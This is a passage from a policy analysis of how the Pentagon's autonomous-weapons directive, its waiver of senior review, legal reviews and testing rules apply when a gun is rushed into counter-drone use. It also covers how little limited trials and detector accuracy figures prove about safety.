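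The process also does little to keep equipment to its original purpose. According to DAU's guide, the Joint Staff, the rapid acquisition cell and the combatant command are responsible for keeping units from using an urgent purchase outside the need that justified it. The only tool the guide describes for this is the quantity that the request form requires. A limit on quantity affects how widely the army can distribute the guns, but it does not stop a crew from firing one at a new kind of target. Improvements that go beyond the validated need may require a new or amended request, so, as with senior review, a modification is more likely to trigger a check than a new use of unchanged equipment.

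When the Joint Staff validates a need, it does not waive the senior review. It confirms a gap in what the forces can do, and may do so before anyone has chosen a weapon to fill it. The Directive requires senior approvals in addition to what other policies require, including those for urgent purchases. So if the sponsor chooses an autonomous weapon outside the exempt classes, the weapon still needs the senior review or a waiver. The validated request would then be good evidence of urgency, since a general, a combatant command and the Joint Staff have all agreed that lives or a mission are at risk.

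Rapid acquisition authority, granted by Congress, lets the Secretary or Deputy Secretary waive certain acquisition requirements. DAU recommends considering it when waiving "a law, policy, directive, or regulation" would greatly speed up delivery. It is a weak basis for waiving the senior review under Directive 3000.09, although a sponsor could argue that the directive fits that wording. The authority exists to speed up purchases, while the review decides whether a weapon is fit to field. The Deputy Secretary can sign both kinds of waiver, and a separate one under paragraph 4.2 would at least show that someone had considered the weapon's autonomy.

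### Faster approvals for counter-drone weapons

In a memorandum of September 28, 2026, Hegseth added a third form of urgency, which applies only to weapons used against drones. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that the memorandum requires approval authorities to treat any delay as an operational risk. The department's announcement, *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), gives the details.

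Officials must use earlier approvals and test data to speed up comparable decisions. They must also use interim, conditional or time-bound approvals when testing supports a finding of low or manageable risk. Such approvals have the conditions and end dates that paragraph 4.2 leaves out, but they still depend on testing. The army would have to argue that its tests against rockets and mortar rounds are enough evidence of how the gun would perform against drones. That is plausible for the gun's aim but much less so for its ability to avoid friendly aircraft.

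The memorandum also tells the services not to review a weapon's safety twice for the same set-up and purpose, unless an important change has made it riskier. Shooting at drones is a new purpose for the gun, so this rule would not excuse the army from another safety review.

If an approval authority does not act within 30 days, the requester notifies the office of the Secretary. Paragraph 4.2 gives commanders no such direct route to that office. But 30 days is a long time for a base under attack, and under the announcement, silence does not count as approval. An official who refuses a request must send written reasons to the counter-drone task force. The Deputy Secretary can grant a waiver under paragraph 4.2 without giving written reasons, so in both cases agreeing takes less work than refusing.

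None of this waives the senior review. The memorandum deals with four sources of delay: radio frequencies, permission to connect to military networks, weapons safety and legal reviews. According to the announcement, it does not change existing policies on the operational use of counter-drone weapons. It is also unclear how much the memorandum helps a base abroad. The announcement describes it as applying across the department, but its title refers to "American Airspace Sovereignty", and Vincent describes its purpose as protecting bases and other assets at home.

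### Britain

Britain makes urgent purchases through the urgent capability requirement, formerly called the urgent operational requirement. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Treasury paid for such equipment and an initial period of support from its reserve. The Ministry of Defence then had to take the equipment into its regular budget or dispose of it. This limited the special funding, much as the American two-year rule limits the time for delivery, but neither limits how long someone may accept a risk.

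British rules on risk depend more on named individuals. Officers known as duty holders are personally accountable for risks to life in the activities they oversee. A duty holder who cannot reduce a risk to a tolerable level must stop the activity or refer the decision upwards. The ministry's policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, adds senior officers responsible for AI in each main part of the organisation, who are expected to manage the risk throughout the system's life. It also requires more senior approval for riskier projects.

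For a British version of the air-base gun, an urgent purchase could supply the radar and software, but a responsible officer would still have to accept the risk of using the gun against drones. That acceptance should last only while the assessment behind it remains valid, so a new kind of target is a reason to review it. The American waiver isn't tied to the facts behind it in this way. But the British system can be slow, because an officer who is personally accountable has good reason to refuse or ask for more evidence.

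### What became of the update

NSPM-11's 90-day deadline for a new version of the Directive passed on September 3, 2026, and no new text had become public by early December. The department may be late, or it may have issued the update without publishing it. The memorandum does not require publication, although the 2012 and 2023 versions were both public.

The memorandum gives few clues about how the waiver might change. It calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, which could mean an easier waiver, but also for rigorous testing and for commanders to remain accountable, which could mean more conditions. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), lawyers at Crowell & Moring wrote that the update might radically change the American approach. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*,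 a joint commentary with Nguyen, Horowitz wrote that people already expected an update, that it made sense given the pace of technology, and that everything depended on its substance. Gallego doubted that 90 days left enough time to analyse the risks to American troops.

Congress could change the waiver more than a Pentagon rewrite of the Directive would. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would put the existing review process into law. The House committee's draft would instead require the Pentagon to update the Directive and, according to *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* (Air & Space Forces Magazine), to extend it to mission planning. The Deputy Secretary can now waive the senior review because it is the department's own rule. If Congress put the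 review into law, the Deputy Secretary could waive it only as far as the law allowed, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to include an exception for urgent need.

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants its planned Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 1, 2027, with some of the powers of a military service. The planners expect the defense secretary to delegate "available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the needed legislation. The new command could then buy autonomous weapons and use them in operations. Under the 2023 text, its commander would still have to ask one of the four officials to request a waiver, but a new Directive could allow the commander to request one directly.

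## Which tests and reviews still apply

A waiver under paragraph 4.2 of the Directive lifts only the senior review set out in Section 4 and paragraph 1.2.c. The testing rules, the commanders' duties, and the military services' duties under paragraph 2.9 remain in force. The Department of Defense's other policies also still apply, since it calls senior approval "supplementary" to them.

### What a waiver removes

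Suppose the Deputy Secretary waives the senior review so that the base commander can leave the air-base gun unattended in automatic mode. The three senior officials then no longer verify the seven points on the fielding list. But each point overlaps with a duty elsewhere in the Directive, and those duties still apply.

| Point on the fielding list | Where a similar duty appears outside the waiver |
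|---|---|
| Human judgement and lawful use | 1.2.a, 1.2.b, 2.9.b(7) |
| Safety, cybersecurity and monitoring | 1.2.a(2), 2.9.b(3), 2.9.b(5), 3.d |
| Realistic testing and fast reprogramming | 2.9.b(2), 3.a, 3.b |
| Training, tactics and doctrine | 2.9.b(8) |
| Controls that operators can understand | 1.2.a(3), 2.9.b(6) |
| AI ethical principles | 1.2.f |
| Legal review | 2.9.c |

The army must therefore still test the unattended mode and train the crew for it, but a waiver removes the check by officials outside the army. The duties in paragraph 2.9 fall on the service itself, so the army would mostly be checking its own work.

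The exception also removes a deadline. The senior officials must verify the seven points before fielding, whereas Section 3 requires realistic operational testing without specifying when. An official in a hurry could argue that a test next month would satisfy Section 3. The main obstacle to that argument is paragraph 2.12.a, which requires commanders to use a weapon in a way consistent with its testing, and they cannot do that if nobody has tested it. But this leaves the decision to the commander, who is the person who most wants to use the weapon.

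At the earlier review stage, before formal development, the officials must verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Nothing else in the Directive closely matches this requirement. If the Deputy Secretary waives both stages, only the law of war and the general rules on unintended engagements cover these risks.

### How the 2012 waiver differed

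The Department of Defense's 2012 version also had a waiver, in Enclosure 3, but it applied "with the exception of the requirement for a legal review". The 2023 version omits those words.

The new text also drops the word "operational" from the old requirement that a waiver meet an "urgent military operational need". The change may be only stylistic, but an operational need suggests an actual or planned operation, while a military need could be almost anything the forces lack. The old text allowed the two Under Secretaries "and" the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs to request a waiver. Read literally, this required all three reviewers to ask together. Now one official's request is enough.

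Breaking Defense reported that both the 2012 and 2023 versions let the Deputy Secretary waive "most aspects" of the review. That describes the 2012 text well, but on its face, the 2023 waiver can cover the whole review.

Neither waiver covers the testing rules, which the 2023 version loosened in one respect and extended in others. In 2012, testers had to examine every new or revised operating state of a weapon. Now they do so as the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation directs. Section 3 now expressly applies the testing rules to every way of buying a weapon, including urgent procedures, which the 2012 text did not. The 2023 version also added the duty to monitor weapons for changes that call for more testing, and the specific tests for AI.

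Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic and Human Rights Watch objected to another change, the removal of several references to "loss of control". The old testing rules dealt with loss of control to unauthorised parties, and the new ones refer to "interference" by them. The difference is probably small for testers. An enemy who feeds the gun false radar data interferes with it without taking control, so the new word may even cover more. The clinic's objection is broader, because it regards human control as necessary to prevent the moral and legal dangers of autonomous weapons.

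### Whether a waiver now reaches the legal review

The Deputy Secretary can arguably waive the requirement that lawyers finish their review before fielding. The requirement is in paragraph 4.1.d(7), part of the section that the Deputy Secretary may waive, and the drafters left out an express exception for it that they had in front of them.

The argument that legal review still applies after a waiver rests on duties outside Section 4. Paragraph 2.9.c requires the services to ensure legal reviews when they intend to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. It cites Directives 5000.01 on acquisition and 2311.01 on the law of war, both still on the Department of War's official list in August 2026. A waiver of Section 4 does not change either directive. On this view, the old exception was redundant and the drafters could safely drop it.

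However, the separate duties already existed in 2012, and that year's version still included the exception, perhaps only out of caution. But the exception also kept the requirement that the reviewing officials ensure the legal review was complete, in coordination with the Pentagon's General Counsel. Under the 2023 text, the General Counsel coordinates on the legality of weapons "submitted in accordance with Paragraph 1.2.c", and a weapon with a waiver need not be submitted. So when a service buys or modifies a weapon, the legal review is very probably still required after a waiver, but with less supervision from above.

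The omission could matter more for a weapon that nobody has modified. The 2012 version required the services to ensure legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not they were being bought or modified. Paragraph 2.9.c covers only weapons that are being acquired or modified. If the gun's crew can leave it unattended without any engineering work, the army is doing neither. In the Directive, only paragraph 4.1.d(7) would then require officials to confirm a legal review, and the waiver lifts that requirement. The gun would still have its original legal review, but the lawyers who did it probably assumed that an operator would be watching. The Deputy Secretary could prevent this by making a new legal review a condition of the waiver.

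The memorandum of September 2026 adds instructions for counter-drone weapons. Lawyers should generally finish a required review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace*, and the services must share completed reviews so that decisions are consistent. Vincent reports that the corrected memo of November 5 dropped a line saying that a deputy general counsel would help coordinate "a fielding review". The memo's footnote describes the edit as removing references to that particular lawyer, so the change may be only administrative, but the memo now has one fewer mention of a check before fielding.

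### What a legal review asks

The department's *Law of War Manual* sets three main questions for the lawyers:

1. Is the weapon's intended use calculated to cause superfluous injury, meaning suffering that serves no military purpose?
2. Is the weapon inherently indiscriminate?
3. Does it belong to a class that a specific rule prohibits, such as lasers designed to blind people?

If the answer to all three is no, the lawyers also consider whether the law restricts how forces may use that type of weapon.

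For the air-base gun, the first and third questions are easy to answer, since it fires ordinary ammunition at machines. The second, whether the gun is inherently indiscriminate, depends on how it performs. A weapon is inherently indiscriminate if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. The guide by Lawand and colleagues for the Red Cross therefore advises reviewers to look at the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, the area the weapon affects, and whether users can control its effects in time and space.

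A lawyer reviewing the gun for use against drones would want to know:

- how often it mistakes a friendly aircraft, a civilian drone or a bird for an attacking drone;
- where its rounds land when they miss, and whether they explode in the air first;
- what it does when an enemy jams or deceives its radar;
- how quickly an operator can notice a mistake and stop it.

The tests against rockets and mortar rounds help show where the gun's rounds will land, although a gun aiming at a low drone may fire at a flatter angle and send its rounds somewhere else. The tests provide little evidence of whether the weapon can tell friendly aircraft from enemy drones, because no friendly aircraft flies like a mortar round.

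A lawyer without these facts has to rely on the manufacturer's description or the engineers' expectations. Few lawyers would call the gun inherently indiscriminate on such evidence, since somebody could presumably use it lawfully against drones over an empty desert. The gun would therefore probably pass review, but the approval would be little evidence that it could be used lawfully at a base next to a town. The lawyer can attach conditions to the approval, such as requiring a person to identify each drone before the gun fires, or having the approval lapse unless test results arrive within a month. But limited data also makes it hard to know which conditions are needed.

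The 10-day target helps a commander only if the data exist. The period starts when the lawyers have the necessary information, so a lawyer still waiting for test results can reasonably say it has not started.

### The treaty duty and the American policy

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I contains no exception for urgent need, so a defence minister cannot waive the review it requires. The article lets each member state design its own review procedure and does not require publication, so a very fast review can be lawful. It also applies when a state buys a finished weapon from abroad, which is common in an emergency, and the buyer cannot rely solely on the seller's review.

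The United States signed the protocol in 1977 but never ratified it. The Pentagon had first ordered legal reviews of weapons in 1974. The country has reason to review weapons even without ratifying, because other treaties and customary rules forbid it from using certain ones, and because it is much cheaper to discover a problem before buying thousands of a weapon. Lawand and colleagues similarly argue that any state barred from using unlawful weapons needs some way of finding out which ones are unlawful.

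The American duty to review is department policy, so the department could change it or make exceptions to it, but that would not make an unlawful weapon lawful.

### Rules for every attack

Three rules of the law of war are central to each attack, however well or badly anyone has tested the weapon.

*Distinction* requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. A drone carrying a bomb towards the base is a military objective, but a news crew's drone filming the fire afterwards normally isn't.

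*Proportionality* forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians and civilian property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If the gun's rounds are likely to land in a crowded street, shooting down a drone that threatens an empty shed would be unlawful, even though the drone is a legitimate target. It might be lawful if the drone were heading for a barracks.

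The rule on *precautions* requires commanders to do what is feasible to verify targets and reduce harm to civilians. They must also call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm to civilians would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, so a commander who has 30 seconds to decide is required to do less than one who has a day.

Urgency therefore affects what the law demands mainly through the third rule. A commander who knows that the gun is untested against drones can still take precautions that take little time. The crew can keep the gun out of automatic mode until something attacks, or block it from firing into the sector that faces the town. These measures are much harder to replace if nobody is at the controls. Whoever switches on an unattended gun has to judge the likely targets and the risk to civilians for the whole time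 until someone returns.

None of these rules protects friendly aircraft, which are not civilian objects. Weapon safety rules and rules of engagement protect them, and commanders must also follow those under paragraph 2.12.b, with or without a waiver. At a base in the United States in peacetime, domestic law governs the use of force against drones, and the law of war does not normally apply. The September memorandum does not authorise compromising the safety of the public or service members.

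### Tests that can wait until after fielding

According to DAU's *Test & Evaluation*, the US Secretary of Defense may let "certain programs" in urgent procurement postpone some tests until after fielding if the Secretary finds that the tests would unnecessarily impede deployment of a capability the forces need. Programme managers and commanders do not have this power.

It also applies to equipment that the department is buying. If the army orders a new radar and software for the gun as an urgent purchase, the Secretary could defer part of the testing. If the crew merely points the existing gun at drones, there is no purchase, so the deferral cannot apply and the rules are less flexible, even though the gun has not changed.

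An urgent purchase goes through a shortened form of testing:

1. The official who approves the project also approves the planned tests. Most projects do not need the full test master plan that a normal programme requires, and a short plan with a schedule, types of test and equipment is usually enough.
2. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation monitors all urgent purchases and decides which to place under the office's oversight. For those, the Director approves the test plans, and the service must deliver them 60 days before testing starts.
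3. For other purchases, the service approves the tests itself. It may have to carry out a quick operational assessment before sending the equipment to troops.
4. For purchases under oversight, the Director also approves a plan for assessing the equipment after it reaches the troops.

The 60-day rule may give a service reason to hope that a small purchase stays outside the Director's oversight.

Under the rules in DAU's *Development*, a service can deploy equipment that still has known faults after testing, "including those related to safety". The approving official decides which faults the manager must repair first, as there is no fixed list. Troops then develop tactics to reduce the accepted risks. For example, if tests show that the new radar confuses drones with helicopters, the base could ban automatic fire whenever a friendly helicopter is nearby.

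The size of a safety risk normally determines who can accept it. Engineers rate each hazard by severity and likelihood using Military Standard 882E, which the Directive also requires. Under the department's general acquisition policy, the programme manager can accept low and medium risks, the executive in charge of a group of programmes can accept serious ones, and the service's top acquisition official can accept high ones. A representative of the users must also agree to serious and high risks. Nobody in this process represents the people who live near the base, although the engineers are supposed to count harm to them when rating the hazard.

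These rules set no general deadline for completing deferred work. The combatant command's assessment within six months of fielding gives the army some reason to finish it, but that assessment covers whether the equipment meets the need. A gun could shoot down every attacking drone and still have faults in recognising friendly aircraft that testing has not revealed.

DAU's account of testing quotes a 2020 instruction. The department issued a newer one on operational and live-fire testing in December 2024, according to DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, so details such as the 60-day period may have changed.

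### What Congress requires

Two statutes require tests of major weapons, but they mainly restrict production.

Section 4171 of Title 10, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, bars a major weapons programme from going beyond low-rate initial production until it completes its initial operational testing. Low-rate production yields a small early batch that supplies test items and helps the manufacturer set up the factory. The statute does not stop troops from using weapons from that batch in combat, and it usually does not cover a small urgent purchase at all. Where it does apply, tests that rely only on computer models, simulations or documents do not count as operational testing, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal law.

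Section 4172 covers live-fire testing, in which testers shoot at a vehicle to see whether its crew would survive, or fire a munition at a realistic target to see whether it destroys it. The text in PolicyRisk's *Major systems and munitions programs* contains two ways out:

- The Secretary of Defense may waive the tests by certifying to Congress that they would be "unreasonably expensive and impractical". The Secretary must also explain how the department will evaluate the weapon instead.
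- The President may suspend any part of the section "in time of war or mobilization".

The Secretary cannot grant a waiver on the ground of urgency alone. The President's power is closer to an emergency exception, but it requires a war or mobilisation. A few weeks of drone flights over a base would be very unlikely to qualify.

Live-fire tests show whether the gun's rounds can destroy a drone, but they don't test whether the gun chooses the right drone, which is the most important question for an autonomous weapon. The army could therefore fully satisfy section 4172 without learning anything about the risk to friendly aircraft.

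Both statutes affect early use mainly through reporting. If the department decides to use a system covered by section 4172 before approving it for production, the Secretary must, as soon as practicable, tell the congressional defence committees how far live-fire testing has got and send them the test report. Section 4171 has a similar rule for major programmes, and the testing office calls the resulting documents early fielding reports. The Director's annual report, due by January 31, must also cover waivers and deviations from test plans, according to PolicyRisk. If the report is classified, Congress must also receive an unclassified version.

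None of these reports has to be submitted before the weapon goes into use. They also cover only programmes that the testing office oversees or that fall under a statute, so they may never include a commander's new use of an old, unmodified gun.

### How the US Army releases equipment in stages

The army has its own procedure, called materiel release, for deciding when equipment is ready for soldiers. Army Regulation 770-3 requires the army to establish that the equipment is safe, suitable for its task and supportable, meaning units can get the spare parts, manuals and training they need. The new radar and software for the air-base gun could pass through all three main kinds of release.

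The army would first issue an *urgent release*, which can be used to supply equipment for a validated urgent need before it meets all the normal requirements. Army testers still have to assess the equipment's safety and describe the remaining hazards and limits, and the command that receives it has to accept the known risks. For the gun, the testers might report that the radar tracks single drones well but loses them in groups, and the base would accept the gun knowing this.

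A *conditional release* lets the army issue equipment more widely before it meets every requirement. The programme manager lists the gaps and prepares a "get-well plan" with dates for closing them. Units must observe any restrictions until then. For instance, the army might send the equipment to ten bases while engineers spend six months improving how it handles groups of drones.

A *full release* follows when the equipment meets the requirements.

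This procedure is a better model for urgent cases than the waiver in paragraph 4.2, because someone has to write down what is missing and who has accepted the risk. A conditional release also comes with a plan to fix what is missing. But like most of the rules above, the procedure applies to equipment, not to new uses of it. The original gun keeps its full release when its crew uses it against drones, even though the testers who supported that release never considered drones. Unless the release or its safety documents limit the gun to rockets and mortar rounds, the commander has to notice the problem without help from this procedure.

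### Which checks can be waived or deferred

| Check | Can officials waive or defer it? | Who decides | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior review | Yes, for urgent military need | Deputy Secretary of Defense | All duties outside Section 4 and paragraph 1.2.c |
| Testing under Section 3 | No waiver in the Directive; some tests can wait in an urgent purchase | Secretary of Defense | The duty to test, and monitoring after fielding |
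| Repair of known faults | Yes, in an urgent purchase, including some safety faults | The official who approves the project, after consulting users | Accepted risks, and tactics to reduce them |
| Operational testing under section 4171 | It limits full production and does not forbid early use | – | Reports to Congress on major programmes |
| Live-fire testing under section 4172 | Yes, if unreasonably expensive and impractical, or in war or mobilisation | Secretary of Defense; in war or mobilisation, the President | After the Secretary's waiver, a certification and another form of evaluation |
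| Army materiel release | The army can issue equipment before full release | The army's release authority, with the receiving command accepting known risks | A safety assessment; for a conditional release, a plan to close the gaps |
| US legal review of a purchase or modification | Probably not under paragraph 4.2 | – | The duties in 2.9.c and Directives 5000.01 and 2311.01 |
| US legal review of an unmodified weapon in a new use | Possibly, where only Section 4 requires it | Deputy Secretary of Defense | The original review and the law of war |
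| Legal review under Article 36 | No | – | The full treaty duty, for states that have joined |
| Use consistent with testing and training (2.12.a) | Not under paragraph 4.2 | Presumably the Secretary or Deputy Secretary, by a separate order | The commander's duty to take appropriate care |
| Distinction, proportionality and precautions | No | – | All three rules, in every attack in an armed conflict |

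## What limited testing can and cannot show

A commander who turns the air-base gun on drones at short notice has little evidence that it will work safely. The army has its earlier results against rockets and mortar rounds, and the crew can run a few trials in the hours or days available.

Improvised uses sometimes succeed. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for buildings and other fixed targets, which aircrews later learned to use against moving vehicles. But a crew can notice that a technique is failing and change it. When a weapon selects its own targets, nobody makes those adjustments, so testers have to find out beforehand whether it works in the new role.

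### Why results from one use may not hold for another

Earlier test results are a good guide only where the new conditions resemble the old ones. The Department of Defense's guidebook estimates that weather, terrain, bystanders, enemy actions and other factors can combine into billions or trillions of situations, so even a long series of tests covers very few of them. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for cases where software meets conditions that differ from those it learned from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that the shift can be a change in the surroundings, such as different light, or a new kind of object.

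A detector that looks almost perfect in testing can fail on objects that were not in its training. *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection* (2026) describes one that picks up the radio link between a drone and its controller. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates with and without a drone link, was 0.992 out of 1. The researchers also tested it on controllers that were switched on with no drone connected, a harmless case they had left out of the training. It reported a drone in 30 of 60 scans.

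A change of place can reduce accuracy as much. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a neural network to tell apart 40 models of civilian vehicle in radar images. It identified the right model in 96.8 per cent of new images from the two simple scenes used in training, but in only 22.8 per cent of images from factories, towns and woodland. When trained on the backgrounds alone, with the vehicles blanked out, the network still identified the right model in 75.6 per cent of images from the familiar scenes, but in only 6.9 per cent from the new ones. It could apparently do well in the familiar scenes by learning where each vehicle stood. The task was harder than most that a weapon would face, since a weapon would rarely need to tell 40 similar vehicles apart, but nobody could have predicted the drop from the score of 96.8 per cent.

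Scores also depended on how steeply the radar looked down. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89 per cent at that angle, but averaged 58 per cent when the angle differed by 15 degrees and 26 per cent when it differed by 45 degrees.

Changing the camera can cause similar problems. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, trained a standard image-recognition model separately on five sets of thermal video and tested each version on all five. Two of the sets showed the same flights through different cameras. On images from the sharper camera, the version trained on that camera scored 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the version trained on the other camera scored 0.46. On the other camera's images, the version trained on the sharper camera did almost as well as the one trained on that camera. Another version missed 54 per cent of the drones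 in its own set and 99.9 per cent in a set filmed from a drone in false colour. These figures are for single frames. A working weapon would follow objects over many frames and probably use radar as well, so it should miss fewer.

An enemy can also create bad conditions on purpose. In the same study, the software missed 22 per cent of drones in scenes of open sky and 64 per cent in scenes with buildings, although buildings featured in 43 per cent of its training images. It missed 65 per cent of drones that were about as warm as their background, and 38 per cent of the others. A drone pilot who learns this can fly low past the hangars at a time of day when they are about as warm as the drone. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists camouflage and changes in a vehicle's equipment or moving parts among the things that make ground vehicles harder to recognise on radar. The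 gun's old tests against mortar rounds provide little evidence of how it would perform against opponents who adapt like this.

Some test results do carry over to new conditions. *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation* (2026) describes detectors that listen for drones and were set to give false alarms on about 1 per cent of background recordings. On a separate collection of traffic noise, the rate stayed between 0.8 and 1.1 per cent. On a more varied set of sounds, it roughly doubled, to between 1.9 and 2.5 per cent. In one case, Lenhard and colleagues found that software trained elsewhere missed 64 per cent of drones, while software trained on the collection used in the test missed 76 per cent.

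Because it is hard to predict which results will hold in a new setting, someone has to check them there. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI, requires testers to withhold a set of data from the developers and to include examples unlike the training data. That helps only if the examples resemble the new use. If a gun that shoots at mortar rounds is to be used against drones, the data the army set aside for testing it may contain no drones.

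### How much a clean trial proves

The Directive calls for "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will perform as required. Suppose the army flies 30 drones at the base, and the gun deals correctly with every one. A gun that fails on average once in 20 attempts would still have a 21 per cent chance of achieving the same result.

If the gun fails with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of *n* attempts without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians treat a failure rate as implausible if it would produce such a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

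*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Trials, all without failure | 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

For 30 trials or more, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same upper bound on the failure rate. After 30 trials without a failure, the rate could therefore still be almost one in ten. It may be much lower, or even zero, but the trials cannot show that. A single failure in the 30 raises the bound to about 15 per cent. If engineers then change the software to fix the fault, strictly speaking they should restart the count, because the gun has not been tested with the new software.

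The formula also rests on assumptions that are easier to meet on a test range than in combat:

- Every trial has the same chance of failure.
- The result of one trial does not affect or predict the result of another.
- The trials resemble the conditions of actual use.
- Observers notice every failure.

Thirty flights by the same drone on one clear afternoon are close to a single test of the gun in clear weather. If the army spreads the flights over three days, and whether the gun fails depends entirely on that day's weather, it has three independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 63 per cent. That is an extreme case, but attacks tend to come in groups, and a fault that affects one drone in a group may well affect the rest.

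The assumptions fail more completely against an enemy who can adapt. If the gun misses only drones that fly low in front of the hangars, 30 trials along other routes will all succeed. Once the enemy discovers the gap, it can send every drone that way, raising the failure rate to 100 per cent.

To find out whether the gun would fire on friendly aircraft, the army has to fly some past it while it is unloaded and count those trials separately.

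### How a rare mistake becomes a frequent one

How often a weapon attacks the wrong thing depends on its error rate and on how many harmless objects it sees. If the gun mistakes 1 in 1,000 harmless objects for a target, it will do so about once every 200 days at a remote base where it sees 5 birds and friendly aircraft a day, but about once every 2 days beside a busy airport where it sees 500.

This also affects how far the crew can trust the gun's identifications. Suppose an attack drone arrives every ten days and the gun always recognises it. Over 200 days at the remote base, the gun identifies 20 attackers and 1 harmless object as targets. Over the same period at the airport, it identifies 20 attackers and about 100 harmless objects, so most of the objects it identifies as targets are harmless. Air defence crews have faced this problem in war, as when Patriot batteries shot down allied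 aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Short trials are particularly weak evidence of safety in crowded places. Even if a gun makes no mistakes with 299 harmless objects, its error rate could still be close to 1 per cent, or about five mistakes a day at the airport. To support a claim that the rate is no more than 1 in 1,000, the army needs almost 3,000 harmless objects to pass without a mistake. A safety record from the remote base, however good, rests on perhaps 1 per cent as many chances to go wrong, though a commander who moves a gun from there to the airport may regard it as the same weapon doing the same job.

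### Using the weapon now or waiting

Waiting for better evidence is also dangerous, because the drones keep attacking while the army tests. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes both the danger that commanders may use a system in a new role it cannot handle and the danger that they may leave it unused where it would have worked.

Three quantities are enough for a simple comparison, with harm measured in, say, deaths and serious injuries:

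- *b* is the harm that the gun would prevent each month.
- *q* is the chance that it has a serious fault that testing would find.
- *k* is the harm that this fault would cause each month if the gun were in use.

The expected harm from early use is *q* × *k* a month, so early use is better when *b* is greater than *q* × *k*. For example, suppose *b* is 4 and *k* is 10. If *q* is 0.2, the expected harm is 2 a month, and early use is better by 2. If *q* is 0.5, the expected harm is 5, and waiting is better by 1. The options are equal when *q* is 0.4, so the commander needs only a well-founded view of whether *q* is above or below 0.4.

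The comparison has to allow for other defences. If machine guns and jammers would prevent 3 of the 4 casualties anyway, the autonomous gun prevents only 1 more. Early use is then better only if *q* is below 0.1.

The army can often run a short trial instead of using the gun at once or finishing the whole test programme. Suppose the probability of a hidden fault, *q*, is 0.5, and a one-week trial would reveal a fault four times out of five and never fail a sound gun. A gun that passes still has a hidden fault with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17. The expected harm falls from 5 a month to 1.7, and the gun would prevent 4 casualties a month. Early use would therefore be expected to do more harm than good without the trial, but more good than harm after a pass, even though the gun would have prevented about one casualty during the week's delay.

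Some useful checks don't require firing the weapon. The Department of Defense describes a team that prepared for flight tests of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. After the aircraft had been through the mandatory safety processes, the team examined how taking or omitting each control action could lead to an accident. The team found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures.

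This arithmetic depends on *q*, which nobody knows. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, provides a rough starting point. Of the 11 systems it could assess in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), it rated 4 as operationally effective. Over the previous nine years it gave that rating to 89 of 167, so 47 per cent fell short in some way. Serious shortcomings are evidently common, and a *q* of 0.5 is not absurdly pessimistic. However, many of the systems that fell short were simply unreliable or failed at one of their missions, and they may have posed no danger to friendly forces. The figures also describe large programmes under special oversight, not old weapons in new roles.

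Early use may not provide enough data for a full assessment either. In 10 of its 28 evaluations, DOT&E lacked enough data from early fielding and early tests to make one. An estimate of *q* by testers who will not use the weapon would still be more useful than the commander's own, even if the testers can give only a range.

The value of *k* is just as uncertain, and the same average can describe very different risks. Ten casualties a month might mean a steady series of injuries from falling rounds, or a 5 per cent chance each month of shooting down an airliner with 200 people on board. To stop the drone attacks, many people would accept the first risk but not the second.

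A deeper objection is that soldiers' and civilians' lives may not be traded one for one. Soldiers at the base benefit from the gun and have accepted some danger, whereas people in the nearby town may bear the risk without any benefit. Many philosophers also think killing someone is worse than failing to prevent a death. One could give more weight to the harm the gun causes. If each casualty it causes counts double, the case with *q* = 0.2 becomes a tie, with 4 on each side. But someone has to choose the weight, and anyone who thinks civilians have a right not to be put at such risk will not accept any weight.

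This objection limits what the calculation can be used to decide, but waiting can still do harm, because drones also kill civilians who work at the base or live beside it. The calculation is most useful for ruling out bad options, such as using an untested gun when a jammer would do almost as well. It cannot make an attack lawful or determine whether the army may legally postpone the tests.

### Reducing the risk during early use

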